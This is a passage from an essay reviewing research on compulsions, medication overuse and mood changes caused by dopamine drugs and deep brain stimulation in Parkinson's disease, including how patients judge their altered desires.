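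Doctors disagree about which drugs carry the most risk. *Insights into pathophysiology of punding* found that 90 per cent of published cases involved drugs acting mainly on D1 and D2 receptors, as the dopamine made from levodopa does, and only three cases involved drugs selective for D2 and D3. If levodopa does carry more risk, punding differs from gambling, for which agonists are the greater danger. However, most patients with advanced Parkinson's take levodopa, so it would appear in most case reports even if it were no riskier than other drugs. Rajalingam and Fasano cite two later studies in which punding, or punding and excessive hobbies together, were more common in patients on agonists. Punding is more firmly linked to high doses than to any one drug.

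### How common punding is

Estimates of the prevalence of punding in Parkinson's patients range from 1.4 to 14 per cent, mainly because researchers studied different groups. According to Scanferla and Djamshidian, the low figure comes from a general group of patients and the high one from patients on larger doses of levodopa. *Impulsive and Compulsive Behaviors in Parkinson's Disease* gives an even lower minimum of 0.34 per cent, and adds that researchers defined punding differently and that some used questionnaires while others used interviews.

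The method used to detect punding can affect prevalence estimates as much as dose does. Two studies of nearly 500 patients each, neither restricted to high doses, used the same questionnaire and found punding in 10.5 and 10.8 per cent. Yoo and colleagues, who interviewed patients or their relatives, found it in 5.4 per cent. Estimates also depend on the definition, because there is no agreed boundary between an excessive hobby and punding. The study that reported 10.8 per cent for punding reported 27.5 per cent for punding and excessive hobbies combined. None of the women in that study had told a clinician about either problem, so a doctor who waits for patients to mention punding will miss many cases.

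### An activity that patients do not enjoy

Scanferla and Djamshidian report that patients often find punding unrewarding and disruptive, yet become impatient, anxious or annoyed when someone interrupts them. They lose sleep and withdraw from other people. Rajalingam and Fasano mention a patient who died of head and neck injuries sustained while fixing a sofa bed.

This is a problem for any theory on which a drug hijacks people by making them pursue pleasure, because someone who gets no pleasure from sorting screws should then lose interest in it. A defender could answer that the reward is relief. *Managing impulse control behaviours in Parkinson's* says that punding may have a "soothing" effect, and a patient who feels anxious when he stops might carry on to avoid the anxiety. Rajalingam and Fasano deny that anxiety drives punding, although they also cite a study in which patients with punding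 were more anxious than other patients. The irritation does not show whether patients are seeking relief, because people get irritable when they are kept from doing something they are strongly motivated to do, whether or not they would have enjoyed it.

Wanting without liking is a better explanation, but still an imperfect one. An addict wants a drug and a gambler wants a win, but a man who catalogues the parts of a radio he will never rebuild seems to want the activity itself rather than any result. Habit could explain why he chooses that activity, since punding is so often based on an old occupation. A weakness in the frontal lobes could explain why he does not stop. In patients with punding, Yoo and colleagues found thinner cortex in frontal regions that normally help restrain repetitive movements. But these patients had also been ill for longer than those without punding, with a median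 of 84 months against 36. The researchers adjusted for this, but ten patients are too few to make the adjustment reliable.

A patient's anger when a spouse tries to stop the sorting is not good evidence that he approves of it, because a person can fight to continue something he considers a waste of time. Many patients recognize that they spend far too much time and money on the activity and still cannot stop. Others lose this insight, and their relatives notice the problem first.

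### Dopamine dysregulation syndrome

*Hedonistic homeostatic dysregulation in patients with Parkinson's disease* (Giovannoni, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2000) described 15 patients who took more and more dopamine medication even as it gave them increasingly severe dyskinesias (involuntary movements). The typical patient was a man who had developed Parkinson's early. Some had spells of hypomania, an abnormally elevated and energetic mood, or became manic and psychotic.

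O'Sullivan (2020), one of the team, later explained the cumbersome name in *Too much of a good thing*. The researchers wanted to avoid the word "addiction", which seemed unfair to people who need the drug to move. They borrowed the phrase from a theory that people first take a drug for pleasure and later to escape the low mood that follows. As evidence grew that these patients crave their medication more than they enjoy it, doctors adopted the more neutral "dopamine dysregulation syndrome".

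*Dopamine Dysregulation Syndrome and Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus* (De la Casa-Fages and Grandas, 2011) lists the criteria that Giovannoni and colleagues proposed. Patients are "on" when their medication is working and "off" when it has worn off.

- The patient has Parkinson's disease that responds to levodopa.
- The patient needs increasing doses, beyond those that normally relieve the symptoms.
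- The pattern of use is pathological. The patient asks for more despite being "on" and having severe dyskinesias, hoards or seeks out drugs, and is unwilling to cut down. Painful muscle contractions, which might justify a higher dose, are absent.
- Work or relationships suffer, for example through fights, lost friends, a lost job or trouble with the law.
- The medication brings on hypomania, mania or marked swings of mood.
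- A lower dose brings on low mood, irritability and anxiety.
- The disturbance lasts at least six months.

The third criterion is the most useful for telling compulsive use from ordinary treatment. O'Sullivan points out that most patients with Parkinson's would meet the standard criteria for substance dependence, which include tolerance, withdrawal and escalating use, just by taking their medicine as the disease got worse. A request for another dose is harder to explain as treatment for stiffness when the patient is already moving too much. Some patients feel properly "on" only when they have dyskinesias, which can be severe.

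Friedman and colleagues describe a writer whose pharmacy records suggested that he was taking 3,000 to 5,000 mg of levodopa a day. By comparison, the Finnish patient described below started on 300 mg. The writer's former wife found bottles of water three feet apart throughout his living room, each with a small pile of tablets beside it. He would walk to a bottle, feel that he might freeze, and take two or three tablets. Other patients collect prescriptions from several neurologists or buy extra supplies online.

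The syndrome is rare. De la Casa-Fages and Grandas estimate that it affects 3 to 4 per cent of patients at specialist centres, and one Italian clinic found it in 7 of 202 patients. Scanferla and Djamshidian give a wider range of 2.2 to 10.4 per cent. These figures are probably too low, because patients seldom complain of taking too much medication and doctors may forget to ask.

### Wanting the drug without liking it more

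In *Compulsive drug use linked to sensitized ventral striatal dopamine transmission*, Evans, Pavese and colleagues (2006) tested whether levodopa affects these patients' brains differently. They used the tracer raclopride to measure dopamine release in eight patients with the syndrome and eight other Parkinson's patients. They scanned each patient twice, first after the patient had gone without medication and then after a dose of levodopa.

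Levodopa released more dopamine in the ventral striatum of patients with the syndrome. The amount released correlated with how much patients said they wanted the drug, but not with how much they said they liked it. It also correlated with punding, which suggests that compulsively taking tablets and compulsively sorting objects share a cause.

Incentive sensitization predicts these results, and they come from people, who, unlike rats, could report wanting and liking separately. But the study had so few patients that it could easily have missed a real correlation with liking. The scans also cannot show whether years of overuse had sensitized the patients' brains or their brains had always reacted strongly. Other evidence makes the result more believable. Levodopa does not make ordinary people report more pleasure, according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*. Robinson and Berridge's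 *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* adds that patients with the syndrome do not necessarily like their medication more than other patients do.

### How close this comes to pressing a lever

Of all the effects of drugs on humans, compulsive use of levodopa most resembles Olds's rats pressing a pedal for current. These patients want the drug itself, unlike gamblers on pramipexole, who want to win money. They decide when to take each dose, and they usually overuse fast-acting drugs, such as short-acting levodopa or injections of the agonist apomorphine, so the effect soon follows the dose. They also keep taking the drugs despite dyskinesias, much as the rats crossed an electrified grid. Cocaine users control their own doses too, but cocaine can produce euphoria, so it is harder to tell whether they are seeking dopamine or pleasure.

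Even a fast-acting tablet takes effect slowly compared with the current that Olds's rats received when they pressed a pedal. More importantly, the rats were healthy and the current treated nothing, whereas a Parkinson's patient without levodopa may be unable to get out of a chair. If patients take extra tablets to avoid being unable to move, the comparison with wireheading fails because they are gaining something of real value.

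Patients' own accounts support this objection. De la Casa-Fages and Grandas report that patients explain their overuse as a way to avoid the anxiety, low mood and fear that come when a dose wears off. *At the extreme limits of L-DOPA therapy* (Oikarinen, Ottela and colleagues, 2026) describes a Finnish woman whose symptoms began at 29 and who eventually took as much as 10,000 mg of levodopa a day, the highest sustained oral dose reported. The average in published cases of the syndrome is about 2,100 mg. She called the drug "normalising", said she needed it to avoid immobility and to avoid running out, and denied craving or euphoria. She did need levodopa to move well. Years later, when she also had a brain stimulator, stimulation alone helped her only a little, but she could move almost normally an hour after taking levodopa.

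However, that dose was 300 mg. Oikarinen and colleagues found no clear sign that she was absorbing levodopa poorly when her dose peaked, or that her symptoms had stopped responding to it, so immobility does not explain why she needed 10,000 mg. She obtained prescriptions from several doctors and asked for early refills, saying she had run short. Hospital staff later saw her hoarding pills, and found that she took them secretly on visits home and kept adjusting the controller of her stimulator. Fear of being unable to move could explain why she hoarded pills, but it is a weaker explanation for why she took them secretly.

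In *Rewarding properties of L-Dopa in experimental parkinsonism*, Plewnia, Masini and Fisone (2024) gave levodopa to healthy mice and to mice whose dopamine supply to the dorsal striatum they had damaged. Only the damaged mice came to prefer the place where they had received the drug. Plewnia and colleagues attribute this preference to the D1 receptors in the dorsal striatum, which the damage had made oversensitive. Relief is another possible explanation, since perhaps only an animal with a movement problem has anything to gain from levodopa. Evans and colleagues found extra dopamine in a different region, so the two studies support sensitization but do not agree on where it happens.

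The timing of craving is better evidence. If patients took levodopa only for relief, they should want it most when the last dose has worn off and lose interest once the next one works. Early reports assumed this pattern. According to Robinson and Berridge, later studies found that wanting can continue after a dose and may even increase just after it. Fear of the next "off" period could account for some of this, since the writer took his tablets before he froze, when he felt that he might. But fear is a less convincing explanation for craving that increases just after a dose, when the risk of an "off" period is falling.

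Friedman and colleagues also recall a man whose nursing-home bed was full of hoarded levodopa. He later developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that paralysed all four of his limbs. Levodopa does not treat that disease, yet he kept demanding as many tablets as he could get and said they made him feel looser. They may have eased some stiffness from his Parkinson's, but they could not have made him mobile.

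Most patients probably begin taking extra levodopa to relieve their symptoms, and relief remains part of the motive later. It does not explain why some of them take far more than they need to move. Only this excess resembles wireheading, and patients may be unable to tell where it begins, because the same tablet both restores movement and strengthens the desire for another.

### When doctors restrict the supply

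Patients resist attempts to reduce their medication, and the attempts usually fail. Lowering the dose causes withdrawal, which is one of the diagnostic criteria, and many patients can get more of the drug from another doctor or an online seller. The Finnish woman's doctors made contracts with pharmacies to limit what she could collect. The writer spent more than a month in hospital while his doctors tapered his dose. He had never been "off" by the time he was discharged, and many years later he was still hypomanic and dyskinetic.

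Unlike cocaine users, these patients cannot give up their drug altogether, because they need levodopa to move. Restricting one drug can also shift the problem to another. De la Casa-Fages and Grandas treated a man who was secretly taking twice his prescribed dose of pramipexole and had become hypersexual. When they tapered the pramipexole, his hypersexuality disappeared, but he became apathetic and started to overuse levodopa. *Impact of Impulse Control Disorders on Sleep-Wake Regulation in Parkinson's Disease* reports that other patients have begun to overuse medication to relieve agonist withdrawal.

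O'Sullivan reports that only 40 to 53 per cent of patients recovered in studies that followed them over time. A review of the evidence found no well-supported treatment. Punding can also persist. Rajalingam and Fasano describe a one-year study in which it did not change in 9 of 11 patients, whether or not their dopamine medication changed.

A pump can deliver levodopa gel steadily into the intestine, so the patient no longer gets a surge of dopamine by swallowing a tablet. O'Sullivan cites a study in which a pump helped a large proportion of patients who met the original criteria for the syndrome. In another study, punding improved in all five affected patients after they switched to a pump, but disappeared in only one. These results suggest that the surges, and perhaps the patient's control over them, help sustain the compulsion. But they may not be essential, since O'Sullivan warns that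 the syndrome can persist or even begin while a patient is on a pump.

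## How patients on dopamine drugs judge their changed desires

A patient who refuses to cut down on levodopa may want to keep taking it for its own sake, or may just want to be able to walk. Compulsions caused by dopamine agonists are easier to interpret. Gambling and hypersexuality don't improve movement, so patients can judge these desires separately from the treatment. Some patients approve of them, some fight them, some hide them, and some see nothing wrong. These attitudes are easy to confuse, because a patient who denies having a problem may be unaware of it, ashamed of it or happy with it.

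### Reports from patients and their families

Researchers can look for missing insight by questioning both patients and the people who live with them. For *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, Baumann-Vogel, Valko and colleagues (2015) gave 150 patients in Switzerland a questionnaire about compulsive behaviour, and 64 carers filled in an adapted version. The carers reported three conditions much more often than the patients did.

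| Condition | Reported by patients | Reported by carers |
|---|---|---|
| Hypersexuality | 17% | 55% |
| Dopamine dysregulation syndrome | 3% | 31% |
| Punding | 9% | 22% |

Baumann-Vogel and colleagues concluded that patients underestimate their compulsions. But carers can also overestimate them. The rate of dopamine dysregulation syndrome based on carers' reports is about three times the highest rate in clinical studies, and a worried spouse could easily mistake a large but necessary dose for overuse.

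A later study, *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* (Staubo, Størset and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same gap. It compared the answers of 42 Scandinavian patients on pramipexole or ropinirole with those of carers the patients had chosen. On the main questionnaire, the average score was 8.7 from patients and 8.4 from carers. On the questionnaire from the Swiss study, patients reported more problems than their carers did. The Scandinavian patients had been ill for 7.6 years on average, compared with 11.8 in Switzerland, and Staubo and colleagues suggest that growing awareness of these side effects may also have made patients more forthcoming. But fewer than half of the 100 patients in the wider project had a carer who completed the forms, and patients who were hiding a problem had good reason not to invite one.

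Although the averages were similar, there were also large disagreements within couples, in both directions. Five patients scored above the threshold for a compulsion, three of them for hypersexuality, but none of those three patients' carers scored them above it. These patients had noticed their behaviour and were willing to tell researchers about it, so they did not lack insight. Their carers may not have known about the behaviour. Staubo and colleagues speculate that the worst-affected patients hide their behaviour out of shame or because they do not want to lose the drug.

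*The Role of Self-Awareness and Cognitive Dysfunction in Parkinson's Disease* tested insight more directly, in 17 patients with an active compulsion and 17 without. The researchers expected the patients with compulsions to be less self-aware, but they were at least as self-aware as the others. They rated their everyday problems with planning and self-control at 28.9 out of 80, slightly worse than their carers' rating of 26.4. They were also more likely than the other patients to say they acted without thinking. However, some of them came from a trial of psychological treatment for compulsions, and people who join such a trial have usually accepted that they need help.

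The same paper points out that knowing one is impulsive is different from thinking the impulses are a problem. One patient recalled by Friedman and colleagues became fascinated by vacuum cleaners while taking an agonist. She had bought several and found her interest bizarre, yet she still looked at vacuum cleaners whenever she went to a department store. She does not seem to have minded the new desire much.

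*The role of metacognitive beliefs in impulse control disorders and addictive-like behaviors* (Triscari, Lenzo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 38 patients in an Italian hospital. About a quarter scored above the threshold for a compulsion. Those patients said they paid less attention to their own thoughts than the other patients did, and they believed more strongly that their worries were dangerous and beyond their control. Paying little attention to one's thoughts could make a new desire harder to notice. But the researchers assessed everyone only once, so the compulsions may have come before these differences.

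### Patients who notice but do not care

In *The Degradation Drug*, an article in The American Scholar, the bioethicist Carl Elliott interviewed several people who had taken dopamine agonists. Marc Mancini, a former college professor, began to gamble while taking one of these drugs, pramipexole. He occasionally wondered what he was doing, but then told himself, "It's fun! How can it be bad?" In less than two years he emptied his bank account, sold a $1.2 million house to pay his debts and spent nearly all his retirement savings. He stopped gambling only when his daughter intervened.

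Vicki Dillon, a nurse in the north of England who took ropinirole for Parkinson's, said, "I couldn't resist, but also I didn't care." She is less like Frankfurt's willing or unwilling addict than like his wanton, who has no view about which desires to act on. If the drug makes patients care less about what they do, a lack of struggle is poor evidence that they approve of it.

Other patients do struggle with their changed desires. Glenn Peterson, a 73-year-old Australian, told SBS News that he had wanted to bet on horse races and had thought constantly about sex, which he had never done before. "I couldn't get rid of it," he said (*Glenn started new treatment for Parkinson's. Then came the obsessive sexual thoughts*, 2026).

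### Patients who approve

The most detailed evidence that people can approve of desires they believe a drug caused comes from nine patients in London who became hypersexual after developing Parkinson's. Tayim, Panicker and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative study exploring the clinical phenomenology and impact of hypersexuality*, interviewed each patient for two to four hours. All nine had noticed the change and attributed it mainly to their dopamine medication, but six considered their sexual desires consistent with their values. Three were happy about them, including a 78-year-old man who called himself "satisfied" and a 58-year-old woman who described a "kind of high". A 69-year-old woman wished she had had more sex earlier in her life.

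By contrast, a 44-year-old man had been having sex with up to 15 strangers a day, had caught sexually transmitted infections and thought of himself as a "horrible person". He said he would do anything to gain more control. Only three of the nine patients felt they had no control, although the researchers based this on a single yes-or-no question.

Patients who approved of a desire could still dislike its effects. Every patient reported harm in at least one part of life, and most thought the overall effect was negative. The 78-year-old stayed at home because he was always thinking about sex. Six patients had tried to cut down or stop, but not always because they disliked the desire. A 47-year-old man abstained for the sake of his wife, whose unhappiness was the main cause of his own. He might not have objected to his desires in a different marriage. The 58-year-old woman wanted counselling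 so she could talk to her husband about her hypersexuality, but said she did "not necessarily" want to overcome it.

Secrecy was common even among patients who were comfortable with their behaviour. A 67-year-old man regarded nude beaches as "harmless stuff" but dreaded meeting a friend outside his naturist club. A 66-year-old woman was ashamed of masturbating because she had been brought up to think it was dirty. Someone who hides a desire must have noticed it and must expect others to disapprove, but may not disapprove of it themselves. Shame can also come from values the person held long before taking the drug and no longer fully accepts.

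These interviews cannot show how common approval is. Thirty-three patients had reported hypersexuality when the researchers were recruiting, but most did not take part. One refused because it would be too embarrassing, and another because his wife objected. The patients who felt most ashamed were probably the least likely to spend several hours describing their sex lives, so the study may make approval look more common than it is.

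### Creativity

Many patients would welcome new artistic energy more readily than an urge to gamble. Spee, Crone and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of experienced changes in artistic and everyday creativity*, asked 793 Dutch patients whether living with Parkinson's had changed their creativity. Twelve per cent reported an increase, 22 per cent reported a decrease, and 7 per cent said it went up and down. Increases were more common among patients on an agonist (22 per cent) than among those on levodopa alone (8 per cent). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, length of illness and several other factors, but their medication records were up to two years out of date.

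Case reports describe patients whose creativity changed greatly on dopamine drugs. *Creative thinking in Parkinson's disease*, a review, mentions a 55-year-old man who had never written poetry until he started dopamine medication, and then wrote it well. These changes do not always come with a compulsion. *Exploring the Impact of Dopaminergic Treatment on Creative Expression in Parkinson's Disease* describes a study in which patients on dopamine drugs produced more flexible and original ideas than healthy people, and this was not linked to impulse control disorders.

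Lhommée, Batir and colleagues (2014), in *Dopamine and the Biology of Creativity*, followed 11 patients who had become creative on their medication and were about to have electrodes implanted for deep brain stimulation. According to *Creative thinking and cognitive estimation in Parkinson's disease*, the operation allowed doctors to cut dopamine medication by 68 per cent, and a year later only one of the 11 was still creative. The drugs had probably sustained the patients' creativity, although the stimulation could also have reduced it.

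Patients often say that their creativity is their own but their compulsions are not. Jackie Christensen wrote two books and gambled compulsively while taking pramipexole for Parkinson's. She told The American Scholar that the writing was part of her and "just took something to activate", but the gambling felt as though something was taking over her body.

A psychology professor whom the magazine calls Hannah made the same distinction. Her psychiatrist had prescribed pramipexole for depression and anxiety, along with several other drugs. She began painting for more than 18 hours a day, and also bought outlandish clothes, drove recklessly and insulted her friends. She now believes "that the darkness came from the pill but that the light was always mine". Yet when she stopped taking pramipexole, she no longer wanted to paint or wear velvet suits. She may have had the talent all along, but her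 drive to use it seems to have depended on the drug.

### What happens when patients try to stop

Many patients have trouble stopping their dopamine drug, but often because of withdrawal rather than because they approve of their new desires. In 2010, Christina Rabinak and Melissa Nirenberg described dopamine agonist withdrawal syndrome, which resembles withdrawal from cocaine. Patients can have anxiety, panic attacks, depression, sweating, nausea, pain, fatigue and cravings for the drug. Taking more of the agonist relieves the symptoms, but levodopa does not, even in high doses.

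Rabinak and Nirenberg examined the records of 93 Parkinson's patients, 26 of whom had reduced an agonist, most often because of compulsions. Five of the 26 (19 per cent) developed the syndrome, according to *Reducing Dosage of Parkinson's Drugs Can Cause Symptoms* (2010), a statement from NewYork-Presbyterian, the hospital where Nirenberg worked. Two recovered fully, but the other three could not stop the drug and continued to have compulsions. All five had compulsions before reducing the dose, and symptoms were most severe in patients who had taken the most agonist over the years.

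Later studies found similar rates. Pötter-Nerger, Löhle and Höglinger (2024), in *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes*, a German guideline, estimate that 15 to 24 per cent of patients who reduce or stop an agonist develop the syndrome. In the only prospective study they found, 92 per cent of affected patients had anxiety and half had pain. In another cohort, 61 per cent recovered within six months, 23 per cent took more than a year and 15 per cent could not give up the agonist. In one study, the syndrome developed in 92 per cent of patients who had compulsions, a high daily agonist dose and earlier deep brain stimulation, but in only 3 per cent of those with none of these.

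These figures count people who tried to stop and became ill. The number who refuse to try is harder to find. Scanferla and Djamshidian list refusal of treatment among the strains on patients' families, but don't say how common it is.

A patient might refuse to stop the drug, or start it again, to keep moving, to avoid withdrawal or to keep the new desires. Fear of immobility is probably not the main reason in patients with withdrawal syndrome. Levodopa treats stiffness without relieving the syndrome, and Rabinak and Nirenberg's five patients with the syndrome had milder physical disability than the other patients. Fear of withdrawal is much harder to distinguish from attachment to the desires, because the same people are prone to both. Someone having panic attacks may go back to the drug to stop the attacks without approving of its other effects.

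Hannah, for example, had taken pramipexole for eight months when she read about its side effects and stopped abruptly. Two days later she tried to kill herself. She then went back on the drug, and more than a year later she began to reduce the dose gradually, without telling her psychiatrist. She did not have Parkinson's, so she was not trying to preserve her ability to move. She had already tried to give the drug up, but an observer who knew only that she had resumed it might have concluded that she liked its effects.

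The 67-year-old in the London interviews is harder to classify. He had tried to come off ropinirole a few weeks earlier and found it "unbearable", because his Parkinson's symptoms returned. He said he would "rather be hypersexual than slightly weird", and that he would accept whatever came with the drug. He seems to have accepted a side effect to get relief. However, he was also broadly comfortable with being hypersexual, so he might have kept the desires even if he could have had the relief without them. Researchers could distinguish these motives by asking patients to imagine a drug that restored movement equally well without changing their desires. A patient who still preferred the agonist would be endorsing its effect on their desires.

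### Regret and "It's not me"

Patients who have stopped an agonist often judge their earlier behaviour harshly. Dillon can hardly bear to watch a documentary about her time on ropinirole. "I feel sick. It's not me," she told The American Scholar. Hannah compares her treatment to a pact with the devil and says she would never agree to it again.

These people may have sincerely approved of what they did at the time, even though they sincerely rejected it later. Mancini thought his gambling was fun while it lasted. The later judgement has two advantages. By then the person knows about the debts and damaged relationships, and the drug is no longer affecting their thinking. If only the knowledge matters, a patient still on the drug should come to the same view on learning the facts.

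Some patients decide to stop taking a dopamine drug while it is still affecting them. Hannah was still taking pramipexole when she read about its effects and decided to stop. Stephanie gave up her second agonist while she still felt the urges it caused. The drug's absence therefore can't explain their decisions. Information is not always enough, however, since Mancini could see his savings disappearing and carried on. His later judgement may be better than his earlier one, but the drug's absence probably helped to change his mind.

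"It's not me" can mean that the behaviour was out of character, that the person felt driven to it, or that they now reject it. Behaviour can be out of character even if the person approved of it at the time. Hannah and Christensen also disown only the harmful effects of a drug and keep the admirable ones. This may reflect how the desires felt, since gambling felt alien to Christensen and writing felt natural. But people also have a motive to disown what embarrasses them.

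Patients can regret the harm a desire caused whether they approved of the desire or fought it. The American Scholar uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We would not blame the driver, but we would expect him to feel worse than a bystander. Many former patients feel like the driver. Hannah, who hurt friends and relatives, called herself "the vehicle of pain for other people", whether or not the drug was responsible.

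The people whose regrets reach the public are also unrepresentative. Hannah contacted Elliott herself, and others drew attention because they had lost their money or committed crimes. A patient who enjoyed a livelier sex life or took up painting has little reason to complain to a regulator or call a journalist. The London interviews probably had the opposite bias, leaving out many ashamed patients. To estimate how common regret is, researchers would have to question everyone at a clinic who had stopped an agonist, including those who miss its effects.

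### Complaints and court cases

Legal cases are even less reliable as evidence of what patients thought at the time, because a defendant can gain by blaming the drug. In 2011, prosecutors in California charged a doctor with sexually assaulting six patients. The doctor, who had been taking pramipexole for restless legs, lost his licence and went to prison. The judge accepted that the drug explained a good deal but said that "it doesn't excuse anything". A man The American Scholar calls Frank was convicted of possessing child pornography after five years on pramipexole. The court rejected his insanity plea but gave him a relatively light sentence because the judge was persuaded that the drug had completely changed his personality. Frank said that his behaviour had not seemed bizarre to him at the time.

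Patients complain about what doctors, manufacturers and regulators should have done. Hannah said that no one had told her about the possible side effects, and the state medical board disciplined her psychiatrist after she filed a complaint. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, petitioned the FDA in 2016 to require a boxed warning on dopamine agonists, and later sued the agency to get an answer. The FDA refused the petition in October 2019. Even a patient who enjoyed every effect of the drug could have good grounds to complain about a missing warning, because they never got to decide whether to take the risk.

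### Warning patients in advance

A warning lets patients judge a possible change while they still have their original desires. Most of the London patients wanted doctors to give such warnings. Julie Gould, who took ropinirole for restless legs, argues in *The side effects from dopamine agonists the doctors don't tell you about* (2026) that British GPs neither warn patients properly nor monitor them afterwards. She has set up a campaign group with three other people affected by these drugs. Pötter-Nerger and colleagues note that several publications recommend telling patients and their relatives about withdrawal syndrome before treatment starts and again before it stops. They cite no trial of whether this makes a difference.

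The individual cases suggest that a warning could help some patients recognize a compulsion and act on it. Hannah tried to stop pramipexole after reading about its side effects, and Stephanie had learned from her first agonist what to watch for on the second. Mancini's daughter eventually stepped in, and relatives who know what to look for could do so earlier. But a warning may not change how a patient feels about the desire once it starts. All nine London patients blamed their medication, but six still thought their new desires fitted their values.

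## Hypomania and requests for more current in deep brain stimulation

Compulsions caused by a dopamine agonist can continue for months after a patient stops taking it, but the effects of a deep brain stimulator on mood usually fade soon after a doctor switches it off. A patient can therefore describe a changed mood both during it and shortly afterwards. On the day her doctors turned up the current, an Australian woman with Parkinson's set off on foot to join her husband, who was several days' walk away. "I wasn't me, and I knew I wasn't me," she said in an interview for Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues' *I Miss Being Me* (2017). She added that drugs "creep up on you", but she knew what the current had done and that it was "fixable".

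### Where the current goes

Surgeons insert thin electrodes into a deep region of the brain and connect them, by wires under the skin, to a battery-powered stimulator just below the collarbone. An electrode typically has four contacts near its tip. A doctor uses a programming device outside the body to choose which contacts carry current and to set the voltage, pulse rate and pulse length. Finding the best combination can take months, and patients largely depend on the doctor for changes. Nobody is sure how the treatment works. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes one hypothesis, that the current silences the neurons around the electrode, as a small injury would, but only while it flows.

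In Parkinson's disease, surgeons often stimulate the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps to control movement. In severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), they often stimulate the nucleus accumbens or the tissue around it. People with OCD have frightening thoughts that they cannot dismiss, and feel driven to wash, check or count to relieve their anxiety. Stimulating the nucleus accumbens can change a patient's mood, as expected from its central role in motivation. Mood changes are more surprising when surgeons stimulate the subthalamic nucleus, because they are only trying to improve movement.

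Stimulation can affect mood because the subthalamic nucleus does more than control movement. Its upper, outer part belongs to the brain's movement circuits, but its lower, inner (ventromedial) part, known as the limbic zone, belongs to circuits for emotion and motivation. The nucleus is so small that current meant for the movement zone can spread into the limbic zone. *Theta Oscillations at Subthalamic Region Predicts Hypomania State After Deep Brain Stimulation* reports on 22 patients who became euphoric while doctors were first adjusting their stimulators. The researchers identified the electrode contact that had set off the euphoria and compared its position with recordings from the operation. A slow rhythm that they associate with processing emotion was strongest about 2 millimetres below that contact on average, and the two positions were correlated.

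Valerie Voon's laboratory has studied the components of hypomania separately. Stimulating the subthalamic nucleus made patients' emotional responses more positive, and high-frequency current through the electrode's lower contacts made them take more risks, according to *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*.

It is less clear how current in the limbic zone lifts mood. The current may disrupt a network that normally restrains impulses. It may also spread to the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of dopamine fibres that passes close to the nucleus as it rises from the midbrain. Spread to this tract would make hypomania more like wireheading, because Olds's rats pressed for current at sites along it. However, the psychiatrist Thomas Schlaepfer, who stimulates the tract to treat depression, said in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* that he had never seen hypomania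 in those patients. At worst, he said, too much current made them feel as if they had drunk too much coffee.

### How often mood rises, and whether it comes down again

*Elevated Mood States in Patients With Parkinson's Disease* (2021) reviews the records of 82 patients with stimulators. Nine of them (11 per cent) had developed an abnormally elevated mood because of the stimulation, and the paper describes five of these cases in detail. The change came during or shortly after an adjustment to the settings, when the doctors were using lower contacts on the electrode, and lasted from minutes to months. Such episodes rarely met the formal criteria for hypomania or mania.

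Episodes can go unrecorded, so a study that follows patients from the start gives a better estimate of how common they are than a review of records. Prange, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Mania induced by STN-DBS*, followed 111 consecutive patients for a year after surgery on the subthalamic nucleus. Eighteen of them (16 per cent) developed what the researchers called mania, and in 15 of the 18 the active contact was in the ventromedial part of the nucleus.

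The two studies differ on who is vulnerable. Four of the five patients in the 2021 case descriptions became elated at very low currents, and all four had a history of compulsions, medication overuse or addiction, or a tendency to bipolar disorder. Prange and colleagues found no preoperative risk factor, but with only 18 affected patients they could have missed a moderate one.

Hypomania also occurs in patients with OCD, but the studies are very small. *Predictors of deep brain stimulation response in patients with obsessive compulsive disorder*, a review, lists one study in which three of eight patients had hypomania and another in which four of eight had temporary hypomanic symptoms.

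Doctors can usually reverse the mood change by lowering the voltage or moving the current to a higher contact. In the study by Prange and colleagues, the mania cleared within a month in 12 of the 18 patients after doctors moved the current to the upper part of the nucleus. The doctors also reduced or stopped dopamine agonists and gave 12 patients a low dose of an antipsychotic, so moving the current may not fully explain the improvement. A year after surgery, the patients who had been manic were doing as well as the others, including in their movement.

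Occasionally, the mania continues after the current has stopped. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a 64-year-old Australian factory supervisor with a history of depression. His mood lifted as soon as the stimulation began. He looked forward to each day and enjoyed company again, though he was more irritable. His wife was pleased that he now went out with friends or fishing and no longer lay in bed. Both strongly resisted further adjustments because he was "deadly worried" about becoming depressed again. The current on the right side had been reaching an estimated 85 per cent of the limbic zone and only 13 per cent of the movement zone, according to a later computer model.

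Nine months after the operation, his doctors activated a second contact on that side to treat the remaining stiffness and tremor. Within about a week he was preoccupied with gambling. He refused to come back for an adjustment, and the police stopped him for dangerous driving. By then he believed that his doctors were plotting with the police, and he threatened to kill his wife. When the doctors turned off the stimulator, his Parkinson's symptoms returned at once, but he stayed manic for six weeks, despite taking lithium and an antipsychotic. He and his family asked the doctors to turn the stimulator back on. At the earlier setting, his good mood returned without the mania, but he never accepted that he had been ill or that the current had contributed.

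He clearly approved of his milder mood elevation, and so did his wife. But he was still in that state when he defended it, and he approved of it partly because he feared depression. By the time he was manic and refused to return, he was losing the ability to judge what was happening to him. That refusal looks like his earlier approval, so an observer could not have told from the refusals alone when approval had given way to illness.

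Stimulation can also relieve or worsen compulsions that medication has already caused. De la Casa-Fages and Grandas found nine published cases in which compulsive use of dopamine medication improved or stopped after subthalamic surgery. In one series, however, 12 of 17 patients did not improve or became worse, and at least seven patients began overusing medication only after the operation. Surgery typically allows doctors to reduce medication by 40 to 80 per cent, which should ease compulsions, but current spreading into the limbic zone may worsen them. In the randomized EARLYSTIM trial, stimulation reduced the behavioural side effects of medication on average, according to Mednet's *DBS bij patiënten met Parkinson en gedragsproblemen*, although the patients knew which treatment they were getting.

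### A request to be a little happier

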